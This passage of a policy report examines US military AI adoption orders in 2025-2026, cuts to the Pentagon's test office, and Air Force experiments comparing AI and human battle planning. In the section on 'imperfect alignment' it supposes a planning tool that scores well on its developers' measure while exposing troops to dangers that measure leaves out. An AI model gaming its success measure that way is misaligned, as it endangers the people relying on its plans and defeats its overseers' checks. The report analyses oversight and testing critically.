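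The strategy also argued strongly for speed. One of its goals was to "remove policy barriers", and it proposed to manage risk "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment". Developers would release a simple version, learn from its users and improve it, with test experts taking part in each round. In the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), Kathleen Hicks spoke of adopting AI "responsibly and at speed".

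The strategy contained little that could bind a programme. Each part of the department had 60 days to name an office to carry out the strategy. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, was later to agree performance measures with the services and agencies.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The Department of War (2026) issued its new strategy as a six-page memorandum from Hegseth to senior officials and commanders. Hegseth described military AI as a race and ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. The memorandum uses the term "Military AI Dominance" and never the phrase "decision advantage". The strictest American orders on speed therefore did not depend on that phrase, though they were based on the same belief that the faster side wins.

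The strategy centres on seven "pace-setting projects". Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry works on simulations, Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant concerns deterrence. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models, and Enterprise Agents develops AI agents for office work.

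The main orders in the memorandum are of four kinds:

| Kind | What Hegseth ordered | When |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Measure deployment velocity and operational cycle time in the seven projects | Monthly reports |
| Metric | Rank a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact | Monthly reports |
| Metric | Measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and base funding mainly on the results | No date |
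| Criterion | Favour suppliers whose latest models can be in use within 30 days of public release | Future purchases of models |
| Criterion | Judge models on benchmarks of "objectivity" | Benchmarks due by 9 April |
| Criterion | Put "any lawful use" wording in contracts for AI | By 8 July |
| Criterion | Review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI | No date |
| Deadline | Name at least three more projects in each service, command and agency | By 8 February |
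| Deadline | Justify any refusal to give the CDAO data | Within 7 days |
| Deadline | Have users demonstrate the seven projects | By 9 July |
| Waiver | Create a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute | Monthly |

Hegseth left it to the CDAO to define the metrics. Deployment velocity presumably means how quickly software reaches its users, and operational cycle time how long those users take to complete a military process, such as going from detection to a strike. Neither measures how often the software is wrong. A measure of "mission impact" could, if officials counted a strike on the wrong building as a loss. But usage is much easier to measure, because log-ins are recorded automatically.

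Because funding depends mainly on usage and impact, and officials rank projects partly by speed, a team has a reason not to pause releases to fix errors. Suppose two teams release updates every month, but one pauses for three months to fix an error that testers found. That team releases nine updates in the year instead of twelve, so it ranks lower on speed.

The 30-day rule favors newer models, whether or not they are more accurate. Newer models often are, and Hegseth argued that frontier models, the most capable ones available, become "smarter and more robust every day". But a model that is better on average may still do worse than its predecessor at a particular task, such as telling a fuel truck from a bus, and the only way to find out is to test it. If three suppliers each release a model every three months, and a test takes six weeks, the year's twelve models need 72 weeks of testing,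 which is more than one team can do in a year. Even with enough teams, a six-week test takes longer than 30 days, so testers would have to get each model before its public release, shorten the test, or finish it after soldiers have begun using the model.

Hegseth also made objectivity "a primary procurement criterion", without ranking it against the 30-day rule. The memorandum defines an objective model as one with no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. It does not make accuracy at military tasks a primary criterion, but it does not prevent procurement offices from adding it. The "any lawful use" clause affects suppliers more directly. If a company's terms forbid customers to select targets without a human check, the company would have to drop that condition for the department, unless the law already required the check.

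Hegseth gave the Barrier Removal Board its powers in a passage about eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, authorisations to operate (permissions to run software on a military network), "test and evaluation and certification", contracting, hiring "and other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". He may have meant to remove whatever holds up testing, such as a shortage of test ranges, or he may have counted testing itself among the blockers. The words "other policies that inhibit" favour the second reading, because they imply that the earlier items inhibit fielding too.

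The board has wide power on either reading. An act of Congress requires realistic operational tests of major weapons before full production, and the board cannot waive that. But many of the rules for AI exist only as department policy, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, so on a plain reading the board could waive them. The memorandum sets no conditions or time limits for waivers and doesn't require the board to report them outside the department. The undersecretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, both establishes the board and receives the monthly reports on speed, so the official who watches for slow projects also has power over the rules that slow them. None of this shows that the board has waived a test.

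### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth justified these orders by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a model does and what people want it to do. An imperfectly aligned planning tool might, for example, produce plans that score well on its developers' measure of success but expose troops to dangers that the measure leaves out. If Hegseth meant the word this way, he was accepting some misbehaviour in military software in order to have it sooner. The Decoder's headline, *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, repeats his comparison.

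Alignment can also mean agreement between offices, and the memorandum doesn't define the word, so officials who have to apply the sentence can cite it for either meaning. Hegseth repeated the comparison on 12 January in a speech at a SpaceX site in Texas. In the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, the comparison comes just after he complains of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". In that context, "imperfect alignment" could simply mean acting before every committee has agreed, which is a much milder proposal.

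Whichever he meant, the comparison cannot hold for every system. Suppose a test takes a month, and an army loses three soldiers in that time because it doesn't have the tool. The tool has a 1 in 10 chance of a serious fault that the test would reveal. If the fault would kill 20 people before anyone noticed it, skipping the test would lead to two deaths on average, so the army should field the tool at once. If the fault would kill 50, skipping the test would lead to five deaths on average, so the army should wait, but under Hegseth's rule it would make the same choice in both cases.

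### The speech of 12 January

Hegseth extended some of the orders in his speech. The memorandum requires deployment-velocity metrics only for the seven projects, but he said these would become "the new benchmarks for programs across the department". The CDAO had 30 days to define the metrics. He also said that barriers to testing were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". He called the new board a "barrier removal SWAT team" and warned officials who stood in the way, "You want to block? You can work somewhere else." The speech changes no rule, but an official who wants another month to test a model has to weigh that warning.

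Hegseth also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. This definition leaves out traceability and governability, two of the principles in the 2023 strategy. Traceability lets an investigator find out how a system reached its output, and governability lets people detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. He did keep factual accuracy as a standard for judging models, and testers can measure that.

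In the speech, Hegseth also promised quarterly "force on force combat labs", in which units would test AI-coordinated swarms and other new methods against an opponent. He wanted the department to learn from failures it had previously refused to admit. Such trials could expose faults that laboratory tests would miss, but how much they protect soldiers depends on who records the failures and whether a bad result can delay fielding.

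### The presidential memorandum of June

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make the most advanced models available "without delay". Adaptation means using commercial and open-source AI where it suits the task. Under accountability, commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for respecting civil liberties and the law.

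The assurance pillar requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing. The terms have definitions a tester could use. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended conditions. A controllable system is one that people can monitor and correct. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. The president therefore ordered agencies to assure something very like alignment. On one reading, Hegseth had been ready to accept imperfect alignment five months earlier.

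Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described NSPM-11 as a decisive shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, was harsher, dismissing the language on rights and privacy as "lip service". The memorandum partly supports these judgments. It replaces the Biden administration's memorandum and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". But it sets deadlines for work on safety, including a joint strategy for managing AI risks, a policy for governing AI in national security systems and standard methods of testing. A plan for computing resources should also include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

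NSPM-11 does not require a new model to pass the standard tests before it is deployed. The 30-day rule for new models dates from January, but the standard test methods were not due until 3 October. For almost nine months, officials were under orders to deploy models quickly without the common tests that the president later considered necessary.

The assurance pillar could help testers in one respect, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system that soldiers depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a supplier could update a model after testing, and the results would describe a version no longer in use. The same clause also prevents a company from disabling its own system without approval, which removes one way to stop a faulty system.

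NSPM-11 also has a stricter waiver than the Barrier Removal Board's. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but they may grant exceptions. An exception can last at most a year, and the agency head must report it in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Hegseth could have put similar limits on waivers of test rules.

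### How the services took up the orders

The Air Force and Navy followed with their own strategies. Air Force Department officials called theirs "directly aligned" with the January memorandum in *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*, an announcement of 20 April 2026, and promised "decisive decision advantage" over rivals of similar strength. The phrase "decision advantage", missing from Hegseth's memorandum, thus reappeared at the service level. The explicit link to the memorandum is better evidence of influence than the shared vocabulary, but it doesn't show that any particular system acquired a time limit as a result.

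The Navy's seven-page Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence contains more than a dozen instructions, including one to create an AI War Council, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. DefenseScoop dated the strategy's public release to 14 July, while MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI* gave 15 June. The strategy's five-stage "Bits2Effects Cycle" starts with collecting data from sensors and weapons and ends with an effect in battle. The Navy will use the cycle to measure how quickly it adapts to changing conditions.

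The strategy also includes a "Wartime Approach", under which, The Decoder reported, the department would assess risks as if the country were already at war. Hegseth had used the same name for his passage on blockers in the January memorandum. War changes the comparison of risks, because delay then leads to deaths that it wouldn't cause in peacetime. But the harm from delay also depends on the tool. A late drone defence may lead to the loss of a ship, whereas a late update to a personnel database probably adds a few hours of clerical work.

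Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, welcomed the strategy as "permission from the secretary to sprint". In the same interview, published in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*, he read it as guidance to stop focusing only on activity and connect everything to an outcome. If Navy officials follow that advice, they will count ships defended or repairs finished as well as the days between software releases. The Bits2Effects Cycle can't measure those outcomes alone, because a fleet can adapt quickly and still make the wrong change.

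The department also issued guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed on 31 August and which took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Such guidance matters because AI can write code much faster than people can read it. If programmers produce three times as much code and the number of reviewers stays the same, each line gets a third of the attention unless the reviewers find a faster method.

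### The cuts at the test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. The services run most of these tests, but the office reviews their plans and gives the defense secretary and Congress its own judgment of the results, so it can contradict a service eager to field a new weapon.

In a memorandum dated 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, including no more than one senior executive, and 15 military personnel (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly, and he ordered the office to drop them at once.

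A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had employed 94 people before the order, 82 civilians and 12 military. A staff of 45 would mean a cut of 52 percent. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted the senior executive separately, which gives 46 people and still a cut of more than half. Civilian positions fell by 63 percent, while the military staff was to grow by three. Officers usually move to a new post after a few years, so with fewer civilians the office would probably lose some knowledge of how earlier tests had gone wrong.

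The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later found large reductions among the action officers, who assess individual weapon programmes. It concluded that the changes had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems. If all 45 remaining staff worked on assessments, each would cover nearly four systems, compared with fewer than two for each of the original 94. The real load is heavier because some of the staff are administrators. The reorganisation also created a technical director and a team for space and strategic warfare, so some fields may have gained attention while others lost it.

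The test office's list of programmes to oversee has also shrunk. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a letter to the department that the list no longer included the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which the Army wants to replace some of its Black Hawk helicopters. The letter also cited a USNI News report that the test office's budget would fall by 80 percent. The Army can still test the aircraft, but the test office, which is outside the Army, no longer checks its work. In August 2026, her office published another letter about the GAO review.

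These cuts seem to be part of the general procurement reform that also ended the old requirements system in August 2025. Neither decision advantage nor the January memorandum explains them, since Hegseth ordered them more than seven months before the memorandum and they apply to helicopters as much as to software. But they affect how the later orders work, because the department began to speed up its use of AI with a much smaller office to check the results. In 2025 Hegseth told the test office to give up work that no statute required, and in 2026 he let a board waive rules on the same condition. Both changes make the legal minimum more important, and Congress wrote much of that law with ships, aircraft and missiles in mind, not models that change every few months.

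### What had appeared by December 2026

Several of the orders had fallen due by the end of the year, but the public record of their results is thin.

| Order | Due | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the test office to 45 people | Promptly, from May 2025 | GAO confirmed large staff reductions |
| Demonstrate the seven projects | 9 July 2026 | The order requires reports to two officials, not publication |
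| Update Directive 3000.09 | 3 September 2026 | No new version |
| Submit standard test methods | 3 October 2026 | The order requires review first, then publication "where appropriate" |

GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, before its July deadline, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025, according to The Decoder. These figures are strong evidence of adoption but not of accuracy, and GenAI.mil is the project whose results are easiest to count. User numbers would be little help in judging Agent Network, which matters more to decisions in battle. A demonstration of that project should show how often officers rejected bad proposals and how long they had to do so.

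Outsiders cannot easily track the test methods because NSPM-11 sets a deadline for submitting them but not for publishing them. The secretary and the director of national intelligence had to send them to two White House officials "at appropriate classification levels", so the methods could be finished and in use without the public knowing. Secrecy may be justified for tests that reveal a system's weaknesses, but it also prevents suppliers without security clearance from designing for the tests and outside researchers from judging their quality.

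Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The department issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, when it created a working group to help senior officials review such weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The test office has a seat on the group, so the staff cuts may weaken these reviews too. The directive's main requirements include testing the weapons and ensuring that people can intervene if one starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies.

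NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. Just Security published a proposal for the update on 24 July. No new version had appeared by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 rules were still in force.

The scope of the directive is in dispute. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that it has no specific testing protocols for AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that kill-chain software, which merges sensor data and selects targets, should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, many tools that officials now call decision support would need the same kind of review as an autonomous drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter definitions within the existing structure. It warns that people confuse "semi-autonomous",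 "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, and a programme given the wrong label may skip a review it needs.

Some in Congress worry that the revision will weaken testing. In a letter that his office published, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned against any revision that compresses test timelines or limits the human judgment of commanders and operators. The office's summary connects the update with the adoption pillar's order to remove barriers to rapid deployment. The clause on the directive itself, however, refers to "deliberate adoption" that respects the chain of command, and it requires consistency with all four pillars, including assurance. The text therefore permits the revision that Gallego fears, but it would equally permit stricter tests.

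Congress could also put limits into law, which the Barrier Removal Board could not waive. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved provisions on 10 June that emphasise human judgment and responsibility. The same provisions urge the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee saw the two aims as compatible. Another provision, which AGORA summarises, would require the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 and to give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration.

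### Did the old approvals make systems safer?

Hegseth and his supporters argue that the old approvals caused years of delay and added little safety. In the January speech, Hegseth complained of "committees and councils that coordinated but never decided", and he abolished three of them. Courtney's article *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) partly supports this argument, as he found that the services routinely took months to authorise software for their networks. Such an authorisation mainly concerns cybersecurity, so a planning tool could wait half a year for one without anybody checking whether its plans were any good. Delay is also dangerous because soldiers keep using the old software, with its faults, while they wait.

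Supporters can also cite the 2023 strategy, which held that each release would reduce risk a little because users would report faults quickly. This works well when mistakes are easy to see and do little harm. If a supply program orders the wrong tyres, a mechanic notices within days and the developers correct it. But users can't always see mistakes. An analyst may never learn that a building on a target list was a school, and then the developers get no report to learn from.

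Critics argue that the capacity to evaluate systems did not grow with the number of systems in use. GAO's findings are the best evidence for this, because they concern an actual loss of staff and not just a fear about future rules. In *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but risked removing critical independent oversight. However, the test office mainly oversees large weapon programmes, so its staff numbers are weak evidence of how the CDAO or a service tests a language model. Fewer overseers also make it more likely that a fault will be missed, but don't prove that one has been.

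To settle the argument, the department would have to compare how long each approval step took with the faults it uncovered. A four-month step that never changed a system would be a good candidate for abolition, but not if it had once stopped a tool from marking ambulances as targets. Hegseth's finding that some of the test office's work was redundant doesn't settle the argument, because a second office doing similar work may still catch faults the first missed.

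The department could cut some delays without losing any evidence. The January memorandum calls for "rapid ATO reciprocity", meaning that one part of the department should quickly accept another's authorisation to operate. This saves months of repeated security checks and keeps the original check in place. Hegseth did not order the same for test results, so one service can still repeat tests that another has already run.

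## How do American solicitations and experiments measure a better decision?

American officials usually specify the speed they want from decision-support software more precisely than the accuracy. In 2025 a Pentagon research agency asked for software that could judge a battle plan 100,000 times faster than real time, but let each bidder propose how accurate it would be. The Air Force has done more to measure quality. In two of its 2025 experiments, software took less than a minute to produce plans that took people 16 to 19 minutes, and in one experiment the best tool's plans were usable twice as often as people's. But having someone check the plans takes up much of the time saved.

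### What the buyers asked for

In August 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issued a solicitation for Thunderforge, a project to use generative AI in planning operations that involve several military services. The DIU wanted to speed up planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment", as DefenseScoop reported in *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative*. The software would summarise information, draft plans and orders, play out each course of action against the enemy's likely moves, and compare the advantages, disadvantages and risks of each course. Staff had to be able to review and modify its output.

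MeriTalk added that the software should support sensitivity analysis, which shows how much a result changes when an assumption does, and should work on poor networks. Bidders also had to verify the accuracy of information the AI supplied, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIU Seeking Gen AI Solutions to Accelerate, Enhance DOD Joint Planning*. DefenseScoop and MeriTalk quoted the solicitation at length, but neither mentioned a time limit, an error rate or a minimum time for review. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that DIU awarded the prototype contract in March 2025 to Scale AI, which is using its own software as well as software from Anduril and Microsoft.

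The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, did set a numerical goal. Its *SBIR*, a solicitation for small businesses that closed in June 2025, sought software to adjudicate courses of action, meaning to work out how each would turn out. Bidders were to replace slow, detailed simulations with reduced-order models, which keep only the features that most affect the result. The goal was adjudication "five orders of magnitude faster than real-time", or 100,000 times faster.

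In *Improving Battle Planning through AI* (2025), a list of answers to bidders' questions, DARPA officials explained that existing teams of analysts could need more than three hours to judge a one-hour plan. Their example of an acceptable speed was judging a three-week plan in 500 seconds, more than 3,500 times faster than real time. This is well short of the stated goal of 100,000 times, at which the same plan would take about 18 seconds.

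DARPA named accuracy as a primary measure, alongside speed and the number of units the software could handle. It measured accuracy against the original simulation or the analysts' own results. A model could therefore score perfectly and still be wrong about a war, because if the original simulation overrates a missile, an accurate copy will too. Three years earlier, DARPA's SCEPTER programme had used human performance as the standard, seeking planning software that matched it at machine speed, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA SCEPTER project seeks to develop battle planning* (2022).

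One bidder asked DARPA whether to include explanations or a human in the process. Officials answered that these were "desirable but not required", and gave the same answer to a question about audit trails. They did require that human planners be able to override the software. They also wanted a range of likely outcomes for each plan instead of a single score, which would give an officer some idea of the uncertainty.

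DARPA expected to supply more than 100,000 courses of action for the software to judge. An officer who spent two minutes on each would need over 3,300 hours, so the software has to discard nearly all of them before anyone sees them. The right to override the software does little to save a good plan it has already discarded. An audit trail would at least let someone find out later why the software rejected it. Omitting the audit trail is easier to defend in a research prototype, which DARPA also intended for war games, than in a tool for a headquarters at war.

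The Army avoided setting requirements for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its effort to run a unit's data, networks and applications as one system. Instead, it gives companies a "characteristics of need" statement that broadly describes the problems to solve. The goal in the third version is decision dominance. DefenseScoop's *Army turning attention to AI for decision dominance* reports that Joseph Welch, a senior official at Army Futures Command, linked decision dominance to the OODA loop and the kill chain. Army leaders have described the aim of AI in command as "human decisions at machine speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

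The U.S. Army's notice *Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) Capability Characteristics* states that it is not a solicitation. By July 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) was distributing the statement as a controlled document, so the public cannot check whether it limits errors or protects time for review. The Army had meanwhile awarded nearly $100 million to a team led by Anduril to build prototypes for a whole division.

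In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of the seven projects in Hegseth's AI strategy. Its AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the U.S. Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department promised rigorous testing but gave no measure of accuracy in this press release. One may exist elsewhere, such as in the contracts. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official outside the project said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

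| Project | Time | Accuracy | Testing | Explanation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge, 2024 solicitation | Faster planning | Verify what the AI supplies | Preference for proven tools | Compare risks; test assumptions | Staff can review and modify outputs |
| DARPA, 2025 solicitation | 100,000 times faster than real time | Close to the original simulation; bidder proposes how close | Plan by month 3, report by month 15 | Optional | Override required |
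| NGC2, statement of need | Faster than adversaries | Current text restricted | Current text restricted | Current text restricted | Current text restricted |
| Agent Network, 2026 announcement | Options "within seconds" | "Precision", without a figure | "Rigorous", without details | Options "clearly presented" | Commander makes every decision |

CDO Magazine (2024) reported that DIU would favour products with a record of improving planning. This preference could protect the quality of plans if DIU counted better plans as an improvement, but a company could also satisfy it by showing that staff had finished planning sooner.

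### The Air Force's sprints

The Air Force tests planning software in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For each two-week event in Las Vegas, companies write software for one small part of managing an air battle. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then try it in a simulation.

In DASH-1, held in April 2025, American and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions, such as attacking a target or rescuing a crew, were possible, permissible and desirable. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that they first worked with their existing tools, then tackled similar but not identical scenarios with new software. Their average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions as people had, with errors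 "on par" with theirs. Counting only valid solutions is a better measure than counting all of them, but the battle managers used the software second, so practice may explain part of the gain.

During DASH-2 in July, six companies and a military team wrote software to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the software was 400 times faster.

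Other officials and reporters gave much lower figures for the same sprint. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, put the gain at sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* compared 10 seconds for the software with 16 minutes for a person, which makes the software 96 times faster. The 400-fold figure is based on time per plan, while the 96-fold figure is based on total time. Ohlund did not give the times behind his figure. An official setting a speed target in a contract could cite any of the three.

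Claude warned that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". One error was proposing infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense pointed out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones. Yet the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both descriptions can be true, since people's plans had errors too. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. Officials estimated that a single change to its algorithm would have raised that share above 90 percent, but they had not tested the corrected version.

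Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No crew could read them all, so the software ranked them. The department's account doesn't include how often the first few suggestions were valid, which would be the most useful measure.

Claude blamed the errors partly on the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "all the checks and balances". He expected a system for real use to take longer to build.

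In September 2025, DASH-3 set a harder task, in which software had to generate complete courses of action, including the refuelling, jamming and other support an attack needed. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took around 19 minutes and that evaluators considered 48 percent of their options viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met that standard. This is the strongest public evidence from the series that software can improve speed and quality together.

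The Air Force itself evaluated the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the judges, explains how they defined a viable plan or reports whether they knew which plans came from software. The comparison is also between the best of several tools and a typical human result. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the typical human result, or the best tool with the best human crew.

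Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the human crews under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for space, cyber and naval forces. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Secrecy rules kept the crews' usual data out of the experiment, so they worked with unclassified approximations. The crews and the software both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the crews forgot or misremembered some of what they read. The company with the best tool had first reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

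These conditions make 48 percent a poor estimate of how experienced staff perform on familiar work. It may be a better estimate of how staff would perform in a major war, when they would be tired, hurried and facing problems they had never trained for. The data would also change, so someone would have to prepare it for the software again or automate the preparation. Ohlund considered none of the companies' tools ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

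Weather was also largely missing from DASH-3 because the simulation could not fully include it. Organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand, a practice called white carding. The known error from DASH-2 had involved clouds and infrared sensors, so a tool could have scored 97 percent in DASH-3 without showing that it would avoid the same mistake.

### Speed after checking

Claude expected people to keep checking that the software's plans were viable, so the time needed to produce and check a plan is a more useful measure than the time needed to produce it. In DASH-2, people spent an average of 320 seconds on each plan and the software spent 0.8 seconds, which made the software 400 times faster. If checking takes two minutes for either kind of plan, the totals become 440 and 120.8 seconds, and the software is only about 3.6 times faster. If checking takes 30 seconds, the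 software is about 11 times faster.

These ratios may still overstate the software's advantage. An officer who has spent five minutes on a plan has already thought about much of what a checker would look for. If the officer's plan needs no further checking and the software's plan needs two minutes of checking, the ratio falls to about 2.6.

Faster software would hardly change the ratio. Cutting the software's time from 0.8 seconds to 0.08 raises the ratio from 3.64 to 3.66, whereas cutting the check from two minutes to one raises it to 6.25. A supplier who wants to save a commander time should therefore make plans easier to check, for instance by showing which weather forecast each plan depends on.

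This assumes that people and software produce usable plans equally often. The average time to get a usable plan is (*g* + *c*)/*v*, where *g* is the number of seconds it takes to generate each plan, *c* is the number of seconds it takes to check it, and *v* is the share of plans that are usable. The formula assumes that the checker catches every bad plan. The table combines the times from DASH-2 with different values of *v*.

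| Usable plans | Software's speed-up with a 30-second check | Software's speed-up with a two-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Same share for both | 11.4 times | 3.6 times |
| People 90%, software 70% | 8.8 times | 2.8 times |
| People 48%, software 97% | 23 times | 7.4 times |
| People 100%, software 25% | 2.8 times | 0.9 times |

The third row is only an illustration, because its percentages come from DASH-3, a different task. With two-minute checks, the software stays ahead as long as its plans are usable at least about 27 percent as often as people's. The case for using it therefore holds even at a fairly high error rate, provided that someone finds the errors.

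Checkers will miss some bad plans, particularly those with subtle flaws. If a checker misses one bad plan in five, and 70 percent of the software's plans are usable, about 8 percent of the plans that pass will be bad. For people whose plans are usable 90 percent of the time, about 2 percent of the plans that pass will be bad. The gap could widen if automation bias leads checkers to trust software more than they trust a colleague.

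A headquarters could also use the saved time to produce more plans. Generating ten plans by software and checking each for two minutes takes just over 20 minutes, while making and checking three by hand takes 22. A commander may value the seven extra plans more than an earlier start, but measuring seconds per plan would not show which the army had gained.

### The sprints of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force connected the tasks from the first three sprints in a larger experiment called MASH. One company's software proposed actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's turned the matches into full courses of action. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now complete five or six. The team had also spent that week learning the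 scenario, which may explain some of the improvement.

Connecting the tools makes it more important to measure their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right in about 73 percent of cases. If each is right 97 percent of the time, all three will be right in about 91 percent. People could catch errors between the steps, but this would take up some of the time saved.

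Airmen and Space Force personnel served as "expert evaluators" in MASH, testing the software's reasoning while its developers sat directly behind them. This setup is good for finding faults quickly but less suited to producing a final score, because the evaluators had helped to improve the tools they were judging. Henley reports a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of courses of action during the second week but does not say what percentage were viable. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund reports "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed", though analysts were still working on the data when he spoke.

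The Air Force scheduled another DASH for July 2026. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Decision Advantage Sprint for Human Machine Teaming (DASH) Event* (2026), the public notice for it, cites a department plan that defines decision advantage as regularly making "better, timelier decisions" than an opponent. The laboratory offered each bidder at most $36,000, which may be enough to adapt an existing product for two weeks, but not to build and thoroughly test a new one.

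Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that crews at the latest sprint faced rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Changing the rules tests whether software detects that an attack it proposed a minute earlier is no longer allowed. Vendors and crews could see "process execution metrics" for each trial in real time, but the Air Force's account includes no results for accuracy or viability.

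Ohlund wants future sprints to present ambiguous problems in which "there is no perfect answer". Such problems would be more like war, but harder to score. Two experienced officers may disagree about whether to risk a tanker aircraft to save a ship, and a single percentage for valid plans would not show that disagreement. The Air Force could have several officers judge each plan without knowing its source and publish how often they agreed.

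The choice of measures matters because the Air Force intends the sprints to shape what it buys. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then commander of the unit that hosts them, told DefenseScoop that the results would go into requirements so that the service could "acquire exactly what they want". Using the results this way would avoid the premature requirements that General Murray blamed for the failure of Future Combat Systems, but it would give suppliers a target based on whatever the sprints recorded. A company that took part in DASH-2 recommended releasing sample data with the request for proposals, which would let bidders find problems with the data before their two weeks began.

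### Evidence from working headquarters

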